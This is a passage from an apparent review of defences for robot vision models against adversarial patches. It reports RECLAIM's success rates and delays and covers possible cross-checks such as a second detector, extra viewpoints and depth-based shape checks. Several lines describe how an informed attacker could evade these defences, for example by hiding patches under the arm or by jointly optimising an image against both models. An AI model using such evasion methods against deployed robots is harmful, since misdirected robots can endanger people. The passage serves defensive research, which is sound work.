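The recovery is large, and without a patch the defence lowers average success only slightly. On long tasks, however, success without a patch fell from 50% to 30%. The defence also reacted to a harmless grey square, which lowered success by almost nine points. On another robot model, NORA, it raised success under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

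RECLAIM raises the average time per control step from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Most steps are as fast as before, but the full comparison every 20 steps takes about 5.9 seconds. A robot arm could pause for that long, but a drone or a vehicle could not.

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on patches made in advance, so no attacker tried to evade it. An attacker who knew how RECLAIM worked might put a patch where the arm often covers it, since RECLAIM discounts attention there, or optimise a patch to attract less attention. All the tests were in simulation.

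### Checks on the whole robot system

Speed could limit which encoder defences are practical for robots that find objects by image-text similarity. Taguchi and Deguchi's mapping robot encodes 25 squares from every camera frame. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, encoding these squares one after another would take 0.08 seconds with no defence, 0.09 with Backdoor as Probe if no square looks suspicious, and 0.85 with TTC. No published study tests these defences on such a robot, and most of their results are for choosing the best label from a list, not for applying a fixed similarity threshold.

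A promising check is to add a second detector that doesn't rely on image-text similarity and have the robot accept an object only if both models agree on what it is. The separate classifier in *Adversarial Illusions* would have exposed the false matches, but it misclassified 15% of the unaltered photographs, so this rule would have rejected some real objects too.

No one appears to have published a test of this rule on a robot. An ordinary detector can recognise only a fixed list of objects, so the robot would lose some of the free choice of words that makes CLIP attractive. The second model should not contain a CLIP encoder, or the same image might fool both. An attacker who knew about both models could optimise one image against them together, as attackers already do with several surrogate encoders.

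Evidence on using several views is also indirect. In the patch tests by Xu and colleagues, the two models with an additional wrist camera failed less often than OpenVLA, which has one camera, but they also differ from it in other ways. Iranmanesh and Liu propose accepting a label only after several real viewpoints agree, but this rule remains untested. MAC's views can't replace real viewpoints because they are all copies of one attacked picture.

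Nobody appears to have tested their other proposal either, which is to check the object again just before the grasp. The same encoder could repeat its mistake, so a check with a different model or from another side would give more independent evidence. The robot could also use its depth camera to compare the object's shape with that of the item it is looking for. A flat sticker is not shaped like a cup, so this could have caught most of the false matches in the household study. A shape check would not help if the sticker were on another cup-shaped object.
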